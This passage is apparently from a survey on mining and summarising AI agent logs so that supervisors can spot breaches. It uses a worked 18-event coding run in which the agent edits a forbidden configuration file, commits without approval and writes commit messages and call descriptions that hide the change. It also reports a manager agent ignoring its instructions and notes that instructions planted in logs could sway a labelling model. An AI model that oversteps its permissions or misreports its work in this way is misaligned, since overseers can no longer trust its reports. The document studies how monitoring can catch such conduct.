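| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 0.999 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.13 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 1.00 / 0.23 |
| WebArena (websites) | 25 | 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phones) | 7 | 1.000 | 0.98 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.46 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 18 | 1.000 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
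| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 | 1.000 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.42 |

The inductive miner's models could replay nearly everything but ruled out little, and Cho and colleagues call such models "flowers". The highest precision, 0.80, came from telecom support, which they call the most constrained workflow. Standard miners may therefore give the clearest models for agents that already follow a strict procedure, but readers need a model least for those agents.

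### What near-perfect fitness is worth

A model that merges states by last activity tracks only the previous action. The graph of the 18-event run therefore accepts the sequence "search, read, create, test, delete, commit, push". Every adjacent pair in that sequence occurred in the original run, so its fitness is 1.0, even though an agent that followed it would have committed a fix without editing anything. A run can also end in any state, so an agent that stops right after an untested edit also gets a fitness of 1.0. Another algorithm in the comparison merged all its states into one, so its model accepts any sequence, and its fitness was also 1.000.

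Cho and colleagues therefore tested whether their models reject runs that never happened. A model rejects a run if it cannot replay every action. The models rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real runs with their actions shuffled. This shows they are not flower models, but the test is fairly easy. The SWE-smith model has 17 of 90 possible arrows, and the average run has 23 actions, so a random sequence of that length would almost certainly need an arrow the model lacks.

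Changing a single action in a real run is a harder test. Across seven datasets, the models rejected 93% to 100% of runs in which two neighbouring actions were swapped, 90% to 100% of those with an extra action, and 77% to 100% of those with a substituted action. They did worst on runs with an action removed, rejecting 61% to 98%. In telecom support, 39% of these runs still replayed perfectly. This weakness matters to a supervisor because a skipped check appears in the log as a missing action.

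These tests do not show how much more precise Cho and colleagues' models are than the inductive miner's, because the paper reports a conventional precision score for the standard miners but rejection rates for its own models, and the two measures are not comparable.

The same caution applies to their claim that an agent's tools and tasks shape its route more than its language model does. On tau2-bench, one graph built from the runs of four language models replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, but a high score was almost guaranteed because the graph already contained the arrows of all four. Building the graph from one model's runs and replaying another's is more informative. The average fitness was then 0.962 to 0.990, which suggests similar routes, though the measure is generous.

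Fitness also distinguished failed runs from successful ones only about as well as a coin toss. The frequencies on the arrows were more helpful. In the example, a test leads to an edit in four cases out of six and to a deletion in one. Surprise is commonly measured as −log₂ of the probability, which gives 0.6 bits for the edit and 2.6 for the deletion (ignoring the small correction that Cho and colleagues make for unseen pairs). Cho and colleagues combined such scores with details like the error rate in each state. On eight datasets of real runs, the resulting classifier gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 77% to 94% of the time. A program could use the same surprise scores to highlight unusual steps in a log, but such steps are not necessarily bad, since the deletion in the example is part of finishing the job properly.

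Action names can distort such a map. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues found 9 states in the graph of successful runs and 25 in the graph of failed runs, which they describe as "chaotic exploration". But they also report that all 16 extra states, which have names such as "user:versioneer", come from the way their program parsed rare tool outputs. A reader could easily mistake this naming problem for the agent wandering.

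### Variation that nobody intended

A map of many runs can also show a developer that an agent does the same job in different ways. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small team of agents 290 times on the same calculation, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A "Decomposer" was supposed to break the expression into operations, a "Calculator" to carry them out with arithmetic tools, and a "Project Manager" to delegate the work without calling tools itself.

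The researchers named each activity after both the agent and the tool, and mined the 290 runs into two graphs. One showed that the Calculator sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses when the input had none, because the language model had added its own. The other showed that in most runs the Project Manager did arithmetic itself, against its instructions. Names that contained only the tool would have hidden this, since a multiplication by the manager would have looked like one by the Calculator.

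Some branches in such a graph are intended. Fournier and colleagues call a branch a decision point if the developer's instructions provide for it and a variation point if it arises by accident. To tell them apart, they turn the branch into a sentence and ask a language model to look for a matching instruction. In one example, either the Calculator or the manager performed the addition after a division. The language model found the instruction that addition comes after division and classed the branch as intended. But that instruction covers only the order of the operations, not who performs them, so a developer still has to check the match.

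Removing the tools from the manager's specification reduced the problem, but the manager still called some of them. It stopped only after the researchers also rewrote the task and the manager's role in stricter terms. They saw both results by mining new runs and comparing the graphs, which is easier than rereading hundreds of logs. This is a toy example, though, with one input and one language model.

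Rare variations take many runs to find. If a branch occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of missing it in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing a branch that occurs 1% of the time, a developer needs 299 runs, counting only those that reach the branching point. Fournier and colleagues calculated that they would need 418 more runs, because only 122 of their 290 reached the branching point after the division. Cho and colleagues also found that rare behavior took longer to appear on SWE-agent, where fitness reached 0.99 after 240 runs but rare commands kept appearing until about the 1,200th.

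Vu and colleagues found unplanned variation in their simulated coffee shop. The drink-making agent estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in four similar ones. Customers in both groups got their orders. Vu and colleagues argue that some such variation is intrinsic to agents, whereas business process management has traditionally tried to minimise it.

*Semantic Feature Analysis*, a follow-up by Fournier, Limonad, David and a colleague, describes a program that repairs an agent's instructions. It mines many runs into a graph, compares what successful and failed runs wrote at each node, and adds a corrective statement to that node's instructions only if the differences reliably separate success from failure. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points. The corrections come from the text at each node, not from the arrows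 between nodes, so the graph serves mainly to find comparable moments in different runs.

### Changing an agent's route with COMPASS

In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025) used process maps to improve an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about companies and the links between them. The agent has three tools. "Search" finds an entry, "describe" lists the facts about it, and "query" runs a formal database query. They asked the agent 69 questions ten times each and drew separate process maps for successful and unsuccessful runs.

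In the unsuccessful runs, the agent went straight from searching to querying 14% of the time, compared with 9% in the successful ones. It was guessing at the structure of the database before looking at it. The researchers added a description of allowed and restricted actions to the prompt, and these premature queries fell from 10% to 5% overall. After comparing the routes of high-scoring and low-scoring runs, they added a guideline to alternate between exploring the database and querying it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines how many of the returned results are correct with how many of the correct results the agent returned:

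| Links the query must follow | Original prompt | With action restrictions | With exploration and query phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The map showed a habit that the researchers could change, and changing it helped on all but the hardest questions. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. The evidence that it became more consistent is weak, since variation between repeated runs fell for only 24 of the 69 questions.

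For the first pair of graphs, the researchers relied on the agent's own judgment of whether it had succeeded. This made an otherwise mechanical comparison depend on the agent's judgment, which seems to have been unreliable. With the action restrictions, the share of runs that the agent judged successful fell from 69% to 65%, while the scores rose on three of the four kinds of question. The later comparison also used F1 scores, which are safer but need a known correct answer for every question.

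### Aligning runs by the data they use

Neighbouring actions in a log may be unrelated, so an arrow in a directly-follows graph can mislead, as it did in the example with two sub-agents. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) instead connects actions by the data that passes between them.

The system first extracts identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, from each tool's result, then links that result to any later call that mentions one of them. It also collects weaker clues, such as a value that appears in one result and in a later query, from which a language model may propose more links. Readers can tell these proposed links from the exact ones, which rest on a matching identifier.

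To compare several runs, the system describes each action by its tool, inputs and outputs, neighbours in the graph, and the original data it depends on. It groups similar actions from different runs into one node and records how many runs support each node and link. Steps that occur in only one run appear as thin side branches. In a gene analysis, the best-scoring run followed a direct path from loading two datasets to the final statistics, while the next two runs made extra calls outside that path.

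In the 18-event run, exact matching would link the creation of test_repro.py to the four runs of that test and to its deletion, although other events lie between them. It would probably not link the settings.toml edit to the passing test at event 12, because the test command does not mention the configuration file. The edit would appear as a loose branch, which might attract attention, but the reader would not see its likely effect. Adding that link would require guessing what the program reads when it runs.

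Wu and colleagues hand-labelled the 234 true links in ten runs and call their first results promising. They have not published a full evaluation or tested the system on very long runs, where readers would need it most.

### Checking a run against a prescribed procedure

If an organisation has prescribed how an agent should work, a program can compare a run with that procedure instead of with other runs. The usual method is alignment, which *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes as the state of the art in conformance checking. The same technique matched activity patterns to the hospital log. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) sets out the standard terms. An event matched to a step of the procedure is a synchronous move, an unmatched event is a log move, and an unmatched step is a model move. Here each log or model move has a penalty of one.

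Suppose a team prescribes this procedure for bug fixes: search or read the code, create a test and run it, edit source files and run tests after each edit, delete the test, get the developer's approval, commit and push. If action names include the file's role, the best alignment with the example is:

| Events in the log | Steps in the procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | search or read the code | match |
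| 5–6 | create a test, run it | match |
| 7–10 | edit source, run tests (twice) | match |
| 11: edit configuration | none | log move |
| 12–13 | run tests | match |
| 14–15 | edit source, run tests | match |
| 16 | delete the test | match |
| none | get the developer's approval | model move |
| 17–18 | commit, push | match |

The alignment has 17 synchronous moves and a cost of 2. To turn this into a fitness score, the software divides the cost by the worst-case cost, when nothing matches, and subtracts the result from one. In the worst case, all 18 events are log moves and the nine steps of the shortest permitted run are model moves, for a cost of 27, so the fitness is 1 − 2/27, or 0.93. The score is high even though the agent changed a forbidden file and published its work without approval, so the two unmatched rows are much more useful to the developer.

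Vu and colleagues found both kinds of deviation in the coffee shop. The agent that makes the drinks skipped the time estimate and then remade an item, which the specification did not allow for. They had deliberately provoked some failures, so the number of deviations is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in practice.

Writing a full procedure is laborious, and an agent may have many acceptable routes. In Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, the developer writes separate rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, and anything the rules do not forbid is allowed. For example,

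G(edit source → F test)

means that at every point in the run, if the agent edits a source file, it must later run a test. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is one minus the weight of the broken rules divided by the total weight. If the other two rules are "never edit configuration" and "get approval before committing", and all three have equal weight, the example scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The alignment gave the same run 0.93. Most of this difference comes from what the scores count: the alignment score gives credit for every ordinary step, and the rule score counts only the rules.

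Elkoussy and Perez also check rules before each call and can block a call that would break one. A program can stop a configuration edit this way, but it cannot tell whether an agent will eventually run a test until the run is over. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 required calls. Blocking a call once with a warning improved compliance for five of the models. Without blocking, every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls, which cannot be checked from a list of the tools used.

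These checks suit customer service in regulated businesses because the procedure already exists. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service agents, keeps a numbered record of messages, tool calls and confirmations, which a program uses to check that they follow the required order. The record also includes attempts that the system blocked, so the check can cover attempted actions as well as completed ones.

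Even a fixed procedure rarely applies in full to every request. A refund may need a manager's approval only above a certain amount, so a log without one can be correct. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) first works out which obligations a request activates, then looks for evidence of each one. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions of the expected and actual steps, their program found all the violations they had planted. The results were less dependable when a language model had to extract those descriptions, and they do not present the method as a guarantee of compliance.

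### When there is no right route

Many tasks people give agents have no prescribed procedure. Nobody can say in advance which files an agent should read to find an unfamiliar bug, or how many searches a market report needs. An analyst can use the most common route as a substitute, but that route may be wrong. In the calculator study, the manager broke its instructions in most runs, so a program that flagged departures from the usual route would have flagged the runs in which the manager obeyed.

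An uncommon route may also be the best one. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) maps 173,846 tool calls by an agent that answers questions about videos. Twenty tools account for 99.3% of the calls, but the paper warns that the map does not rank tools by importance. The agent calls a specialist tool only when a question needs it, so the arrows to that tool will always show low counts, however useful it is. Similarly, the COMPASS agent did worse on its hardest questions once it had to follow the route that worked elsewhere.

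The same is true of event 11. If the developer had asked the agent to change the project's date format, editing settings.toml might have been the right fix, and the arrow from "test" to "edit configuration" would have been just as rare.

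## Naming the steps and putting them into sentences

After a program groups the 18 events, it has only a list of ranges: 1–4, 5–6, 7–12, 13–15 and 16–18. Some methods label such groups "A_Activity 1" or reduce them to a single letter, but a developer wants to know what the agent did in each step, to which files and with what result. The software can take the words for this from the events themselves, a table of rules, sentence templates or a language model. Wording that carries more meaning is generally harder for a program to check against the log.

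### Names from events and rules

The simplest name for a step is a list of its distinct events. For events 7 to 12, this gives "edit parser.py, run test_repro.py, edit settings.toml". The name is accurate and shows the forbidden edit at event 11, but a step that changed 40 files would have a name with at least 40 parts. Naming the step after its most common event keeps the name short, but here the name would be "run test_repro.py", which leaves out all three edits.

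A rule table, such as Graphectory's phase rules, gives each event one of a few fixed labels. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a tool for judging the quality of coding runs, uses four labels: exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). Its rules track which files the agent has edited.

Different rule tables can give the same action different labels. If the agent had reread parser.py after editing it at event 9, AgentLens would label the reread as verification, while Graphectory's rules would label it as localisation. Both tables give the forbidden edit at event 11 the same label as events 7 and 9.

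### Sentence templates

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the log, such as "The agent edited [file] [number] times". Researchers were generating text from business processes before language models could do this. *Process-To-Text* (Fontenla-Seco, Lama and Bugarín, 2023; first published in 2021) distinguishes earlier work that describes a process model, usually a tidy one drawn by hand, from work that describes recorded activities without considering the process they belong to.

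*BePT* (2019) presents a generator that describes process models in text, and measures how well the text's indentation follows the nesting of activities in the model. On well-structured models from SAP, BePT and the earlier generators all scored a perfect 1.00. On unstructured models, BePT did better than the others but scored only 0.42 and 0.25. Models discovered from agent runs are often unstructured too, so text that follows them may be hard to read.

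Process-To-Text starts from the log instead. It discovers a process model, replays each case on it, calculates durations and frequencies, and fills sentence templates with the results. Fontenla-Seco and colleagues applied it to the records of 639 heart patients at a Spanish hospital. The patients had followed 622 different paths, and even a graph of the 20 most common was hard for doctors to follow. With Process-To-Text, they can instead read in one sentence that 33% of patients went from a planning meeting to surgery, after about seven weeks.

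Fontenla-Seco, Lama and colleagues (2022) asked fifteen cardiology experts to rate sentences from a fuller version of the system, described in *A framework for the automatic description of healthcare processes in natural language*. The experts' ratings averaged 4.07 out of 5 on questions about clarity, usefulness and effect on their work, and 4.28 on whether they preferred text to the usual graphs. These results are encouraging, but they measure opinion. The researchers had also met medical experts beforehand to learn what they wanted to know, whereas the developers of a general tool for agent logs would have to guess.

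Templates can mislead as well. One of the hospital sentences describes 59.30% of cases as "approximately half", though it gives the exact figure in brackets. A template for agent logs could avoid this problem by reporting counts, since "two tests failed" is no harder to read than "a few tests failed".

### Choosing labels from a closed list

Templates work well for actions and results but not for purposes. A separate language model can infer a purpose from context, and giving it a closed list of labels limits what it can write.

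Shirali, Fani Sani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based event abstraction and integration for IoT-sourced logs*, tested this on 146 days of data from a woman who lived alone. Whenever a sensor changed, their program sent GPT-4 the old and new readings, an explanation of the sensors, the permitted labels and a few examples. The researchers compared its answers with labels that came from expert rules and manual corrections:

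| Source | Number of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sensors in the home | 21 | 0.81 |
| smartphone | 13 | 0.97 |
| wristband | 3 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 did worst when the right answer was "no activity", often choosing an activity such as watching television instead. Newer models would probably do better, but the same mistake would matter in an agent log. A labelling model might give a purpose to an edit that had none, or label it as part of the task without evidence.

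In a second test, GPT-4 received the correct labels and had to turn them into an event log with start and end times. It returned 15,420 events instead of 17,165, partly because it merged consecutive events with the same label. Such merging could turn three failed attempts into one in an account of the example.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, sorted agent behaviour into 10 broad actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. A language model labels passages in the agent's thoughts and actions and quotes the exact text behind each label. It then divides the run into sessions and writes a short summary of each. It divided one failed bug fix into five sessions: searching for the bug, hitting a dead end, hitting a second dead end, finding the correct file, and patching, recovering and submitting. A phase rule would probably have called the first four "localisation",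 so the model's version is much closer to how a person would describe the run.

A program can check that each label is on the permitted list, but this check can't detect a permitted label on the wrong event. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a separate instance of Claude labelled each run, and all 96 records passed this check. The researchers also treated the runs as data and never as instructions to the labelling model. This precaution is sensible because an agent, or a web page it has read, could otherwise influence the labels by including instructions in the log.

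### Letting a model define the categories

Somebody has to write a closed list in advance, and it may not suit a new kind of task. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model write the list. They ran a security-testing agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers. The labelling then took three stages:

1. The model read the runs and proposed categories for the agent's commands and for the output that came back.
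2. It merged categories with similar meanings.
3. It went through each run again and gave every command and its output a label from the merged list.

The Alergia algorithm then learned a Markov chain, a graph with a probability on each arrow, from the labelled runs. Alergia merges points in different runs only if what follows them is similar. The same label can therefore appear in several places in the graph, unlike in the models of Cho and colleagues, which have one state per activity.

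The chain for one computer showed that when the agent found permissions it could exploit, it used them immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. A reader would have had to compare 20 logs to notice this. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also shortened some of the chains to explain how the agent succeeded, reducing one from 57 states to 7 by removing loops and keeping only paths that led to success. These cuts suit an explanation of a successful attack, but they remove failures and detours that a supervisor may be looking for. In another chain, the shortening merged an important step, reading a particular file, into a block of general exploration.

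Some evidence suggests that the categories capture something real. When a program used the chains to guide a much smaller model one step at a time, the model's successes rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. However, the program also suggested specific commands, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed to the improvement. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the chains.

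Runs are harder to compare when a language model names their steps freely. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a strong agent's run with a weak agent's to find the steps the weak agent leaves out. A language model gives each step one of six fixed roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short tag that it makes up, such as "borderless_table_fallback". The model labels both runs together, because it may give the same technique two different tags if it labels them separately.

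Such drift increases the distance between two runs under their measure. Two matched steps add a penalty of 0 if both the role and the tag agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the tag agrees, and 1 if neither does. Each unmatched step adds 1. The program matches the steps in order, choosing the matching with the lowest total penalty, and divides that total by the combined number of steps in both runs. If two runs contain the same five steps but every tag has drifted, the distance is (5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, although the agents did the same work.

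A model can also write the whole account freely. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to summarise each training run as a few major phases, with the main operations and outcome of each. A model then judges whether any phase in the second half contains exceptionally valuable work, and the agent receives a bonus reward if one does. On one benchmark, where the finished agent averages 648 tool calls per run, the agent's score rose from 22.7 to 24.6 with the bonus. The summaries were therefore useful for training, but this does not show that they were accurate.

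### How stable the labels are

Unlike a rule table, a language model may not give the same labels every time, and researchers have measured the variation in several ways. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), a model marked one key step in each of 150 web-browsing runs, and that step determined the labels of the steps before and after it. The researchers repeated this three times. In *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent runs step by step, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions about the same runs. Gao and colleagues compared three models with each other and two people with each other. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and one model labelled the same 56 steps.

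Most of these studies report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Who labelled | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| one model, three times | *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* | 90.9% between pairs, 86.4% among all three |
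| two models | Huang and colleagues | 91%, κ = 0.82 |
| three models | Gao and colleagues | κ = 0.76 (actions), 0.71 (sub-actions), 0.65 (finest categories) |
| two people | Gao and colleagues | κ = 0.81, 0.44 and 0.27 for the same levels |
| one person and one model | *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | κ = 0.11 to 0.43 for four of the ten groups |

The two percentages near 91 are less impressive than they look. In the study of web agents, the position of the key step still moved by 1.75 steps on average, in runs of about 17 steps. A shift of that size could easily move event 11 from one step to another. The figures from Huang and colleagues imply that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, as with a balanced yes-or-no question, which is much easier than choosing among 120 categories.

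The results from Gao and colleagues suggest that broad labels are fairly reliable but fine ones are not. On the finest categories, agreement was much higher among the three models than between the two people. The models may have applied the long list of labels more consistently, or they may share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. The comparison also covered only passages that all three models had labeled, which probably raised the agreement scores.

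The low scores in the last row come from a small sample and an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model labeled 18 of the 56 steps as containing reasoning, while the person labeled 8. Saving the first set of labels lets a developer see the same account each time, but this only hides the variation.

### Words that come from the agent

A separate model can still repeat the agent's account, because the agent wrote some of the log. The scaffold records tool names, exit statuses, times and sometimes file changes. The agent writes the commit messages, names of new scripts, to-do items, reasons it gives between calls and, in some scaffolds, short descriptions attached to commands.

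File paths and commands also come from the agent, but the scaffold acts on them. If the agent asks to edit settings.toml and the call succeeds, settings.toml changes. A description such as "restore default date format" doesn't affect what the call does, so it can be false without causing an error.

Suppose the agent in the example attached that description to event 11, had "fix date parsing" and "clean up" on its to-do list, and wrote the commit message "Fix date parsing in parser.py". A labelling model that reads everything might produce the labels in the second column:

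| Events | Label with the agent's words | Where the words come from | Label without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | reproduce the bug | the name test_repro.py | create a file and run it; the run fails |
| 7–10 | fix date parsing | to-do item | edit parser.py twice; the new file fails after each edit |
| 11 | restore default date format | call description | edit settings.toml |
| 16 | clean up | to-do item | delete the file created at event 5 |
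| 17 | commit the fix to parser.py | commit message | commit changes to parser.py and settings.toml |

The labels in the second column are easier to read, but two of them would mislead the developer. The label for event 11 makes a forbidden change look like routine maintenance, and the label for event 17 omits the configuration file. A labelling model may also rely too heavily on what the agent wrote. The labels for the full test runs at events 13 and 15 stay the same because they are based on the command and its output.

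Rules can depend on the agent's wording too. If the agent had named its test check.py and Graphectory's rules did not classify it as a test, they would count event 5 as the first patch. The phase string would change from L₆PVPVPV₂PV to L₄PVPVPVPV₂PV, with five rounds of patching and validation instead of four for the same work.

Some labels in the study by Gao and colleagues are based entirely on what the agent wrote. In one run, the agent wrote that testing would be prudent but that it could not run the server, then submitted its patch anyway. The model labelled this as the agent recognising the limits of its knowledge and then submitting. Without the agent's remarks, the log would still show a submission with no test after the last edit, which is the fact a supervisor most needs, but it would not show the reason. Lan and colleagues also keep the agent's stated reason for choosing a skill,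 which is a packaged set of instructions.

Leaving out all of the agent's words makes an account more independent but removes most of the reasons for its actions. A compromise is to quote the agent's words as claims, as in "edited settings.toml; the agent described this as 'restore default date format'". A test's exit status is also less reliable when the agent wrote the test, since a test that checks nothing will always pass.

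### Boundaries that the agent declares

An agent can influence how its log is divided into steps as well as what the steps are called. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) describes agents that are instructed to declare their hypothesis about the cause of a problem whenever they adopt a new one. Everything up to the next declaration forms one phase, and the hypothesis can serve as its heading. Wei developed the method to produce training data, but the headings would also suit a reader. The declarations averaged 52 tokens and added 9.8% to what the agents wrote.

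To test whether the phases were meaningful, Wei removed every declaration and asked a model to match blocks of actions to the hypotheses behind them. It matched 48.4% correctly, compared with 22.2% by chance. In a larger test, the model correctly matched 49.5% of the declared phases and 43.1% of blocks made by cutting the same runs into equal lengths. The agent's boundaries therefore contain information, but equal cuts preserve much of it.

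Wei then tried to find the boundaries in 13 runs by reading only the commands, their output and a plain description of each command. Wei placed 62 marks and matched 24 of 40 boundaries to within one step, compared with 11.5 for random guesses. A mechanical rule that cut after each test run did no better than chance. This suggests that an agent often changes its mind at points other than those where it moves from editing to testing, which is a problem for phase rules.

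A supervisor cannot use the method to divide a log that already exists, because the instruction has to be in place before the run. The method also bases the structure of the account on the agent's own declarations, so the agent decides how visible its own breach is. If it declares "parser.py confuses the day and the month" before event 7 and makes no further declaration, events 7 to 18 form a single phase under a heading about parser.py, which hides the forbidden edit at event 11. If it also declares "the configuration sets the wrong date order" before event 11, the edit starts a separate phase.

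### The example in five sentences

The table gives two accounts of the 18-event run. A program could write the left one with templates, using only paths, counts and results. The right one is the kind a language model might write freely.

| Events | Template account | Freer account |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The agent searched the code, read parser.py twice and read utils.py once. | The agent looked for the code that handles dates. |
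| 5–6 | It created test_repro.py and ran it; the run failed. | It wrote a test that reproduced the bug. |
| 7–12 | It edited parser.py twice and settings.toml once, and ran test_repro.py after each edit; the runs failed, failed and passed. | After two failed attempts in the parser, it found that a setting was the cause and corrected it. |
| 13–15 | It ran all tests, and two failed; it edited parser.py and ran all tests again, and they passed. | This change broke two other tests, so it adjusted the parser until everything passed. |
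| 16–18 | It deleted test_repro.py, committed changes to parser.py and settings.toml, and pushed the commit. | It tidied up and published the fix. |

The freer account is more pleasant to read and explains why each step followed the one before. Both accounts show that the agent changed something besides the parser, which the agent's own report left out. But the template account names the forbidden file twice, while the freer one presents the change as a correction.

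A program can check the whole template account by confirming that each of the 18 events belongs to exactly one sentence, rebuilding each sentence from the events beside it, and comparing the two versions word for word. Any difference means someone altered the text or the log, or the software has a fault. The check doesn't show that the template includes everything a reader needs, since a template that produced only "edited two files" would also pass.

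A program can check the freer account's event numbers and counts ("two failed attempts", "two other tests"), and whether each file the account names occurs in the events listed beside it. It can also flag any file that the agent changed but the account doesn't name. Here it would flag settings.toml, which the account calls only "a setting".

*PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind in a tool that answers questions about business event logs. One language model writes scripts that calculate the figures, and another writes a report from the results. The report has to refer to each table or chart in a fixed format. If a table or chart does not exist, a program rejects the reference and makes the model try again. This prevents the model from citing invented tables or charts, but it could still misinterpret real ones.

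No program could confirm from this log that "a setting was the cause" or that the change "broke two other tests". The order of events does not prove the first claim. The second is uncertain because the agent never ran the full test suite before event 13, so the two tests may already have been failing when the agent started.

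## What an abstracted log can hide, and how to keep it visible

Most of the methods so far shorten a log by replacing many similar events with one entry, so they work best on frequent events. But an agent may break an instruction only once. In the 18-event run, the developer most needs to know about event 11, the edit to settings.toml, and these methods easily hide it.

### Where event 11 disappears

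Event 11 can disappear at any of six stages between the agent's action and the developer's screen:

| Stage | Event 11 disappears if | It stays visible if |
|---|---|---|
| recording | the log keeps only tool names, times and status codes | the log keeps each call's arguments |
| splitting commands | the edit shares a shell call with a test, and the parser labels the call "run test" | the parser gives each command its own action |
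| naming actions | the name is only "edit" | the name includes the file or its role |
| grouping | the edit falls inside a loop or a step named after the parser | a rule keeps configuration edits apart |
| mapping many runs | a filter removes rare arrows | the map keeps them |
| writing sentences | the heading is "fix the parser" | the sentence lists every changed file |

Protecting the event at one stage does not help if the next stage loses it. Early losses are also harder to repair, because a later program can look up a path that the log kept as an attribute, but not one it never recorded.

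A process map can also keep an event but lose its meaning. Leemans and Fahland (2019), in *Information-preserving abstractions of event data in process mining*, study how much information about a process survives in a directly-follows graph and propose two alternatives to overcome its limitations. The example shows one limitation. Suppose the agent had edited settings.toml at event 9 and parser.py at event 11, instead of the other way round. The new test would then have passed right after an edit to the parser rather than the configuration, but the graph would be identical because, even with file names included, every pair of neighbouring actions would occur as often as before.

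### Filters that remove rare behaviour

A reasonable filter can hide a breach. Cho and colleagues' program for drawing process maps drops most arrows that occurred only once, to remove "one-off digressions". If event 11 is named "edit configuration" and is the only configuration edit in 1,000 bug fixes, the filter removes the arrow from "test" to "edit configuration". It keeps the arrow back to "test" because no other arrow leaves "edit configuration". The map then contains a node that no run can reach.

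This would barely lower the fitness score. If replay stops at event 11, the run scores 10/18, or 0.56. If the other 999 runs replay perfectly, the average is still 0.9996. A model can therefore reach the fitness of at least 0.997 that Cho and colleagues report and still omit the kind of event a supervisor is looking for. In some of their datasets, the file would be missing even before filtering, because the activity names come from tools such as "str_replace_editor" and leave out what the agent edited.

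Filtering is routine in business process mining. *Turning Logs into Lumber* (Liu, Stein Dani et al., 2023) reviewed 86 case studies that described how analysts had prepared their logs. The analysts filtered the log in 55 of them and grouped events in 37. In 13, they removed rare sequences of activities, called infrequent variants, partly to keep the software from producing incomprehensible models. Removing these variants is sensible for a manager who wants to see the usual process.

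Even for that purpose, frequency can be the wrong criterion. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) compares five ways of filtering activities on 17 event logs and concludes that removing infrequent activities can make the model worse. It recommends instead removing "chaotic" activities, which can occur at almost any point. In a log of someone's daily life at home, removing three chaotic activities left a clear routine of going to bed, making breakfast and taking a shower. Removing the three rarest activities left "use toilet" in the model, and that could be followed by going back to bed, showering or leaving the house. In agent logs, the closest equivalent to a chaotic activity is probably reading a file. A filter that dropped reads would shorten the example by three events and keep event 11.

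*Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) reports a similar problem with choosing models by score. The models with the best F-scores tended to leave out infrequent activities. In two of the logs, these included cancelling an order and appealing against a fine, which may matter a lot even though they are rare. The paper's method can ignore unusual sequences while keeping rare activities in the model.

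Van Houdt, Depaire and Martin (2021), in *Unsupervised Event Abstraction in a Process Mining Context*, found that grouping events generally lowered the fitness and precision of process models while making them only slightly less complex. In a larger test on 400 event logs, Van Houdt, de Leoni and colleagues (2024) found that abstraction raised precision but lowered fitness, and that the gain in simplicity depended heavily on the technique. Smaller samples of the same results led to contradictory conclusions, so success on one or two logs is weak evidence that a technique will work on the next.

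### How rare the important events are

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 recorded actions for commands that are hard to undo. They looked for forced pushes, which can overwrite other people's work in the shared copy; hard resets, which discard unsaved changes; and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. They found 1,148, or 0.3% of the actions, an average of roughly one for every five sessions. An abstraction could omit all of them and still cover 99.7% of the log.

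A coarse set of action types could hide destructive commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare plans, reports and logs using six action types, one of which covers running commands, tests and builds. A recursive delete can therefore get the same label as a test run.

The 0.3% is not a rate of misbehaviour, since a user may have asked for the delete or the reset. It also leaves out many breaches. In the 18-event run, the patterns don't match the ordinary push, the deletion of a single file or event 11, so a search for irreversible commands would flag nothing in the run.

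### Measuring what a summary loses

Four measures can describe the quality of a summary:

reduction = 1 − (entries in the summary / events in the log)

coverage = events that belong to some entry / events in the log

boundary agreement = 2*m* / (*b* + *h*)

visibility = important events that a reader can identify / important events in the log

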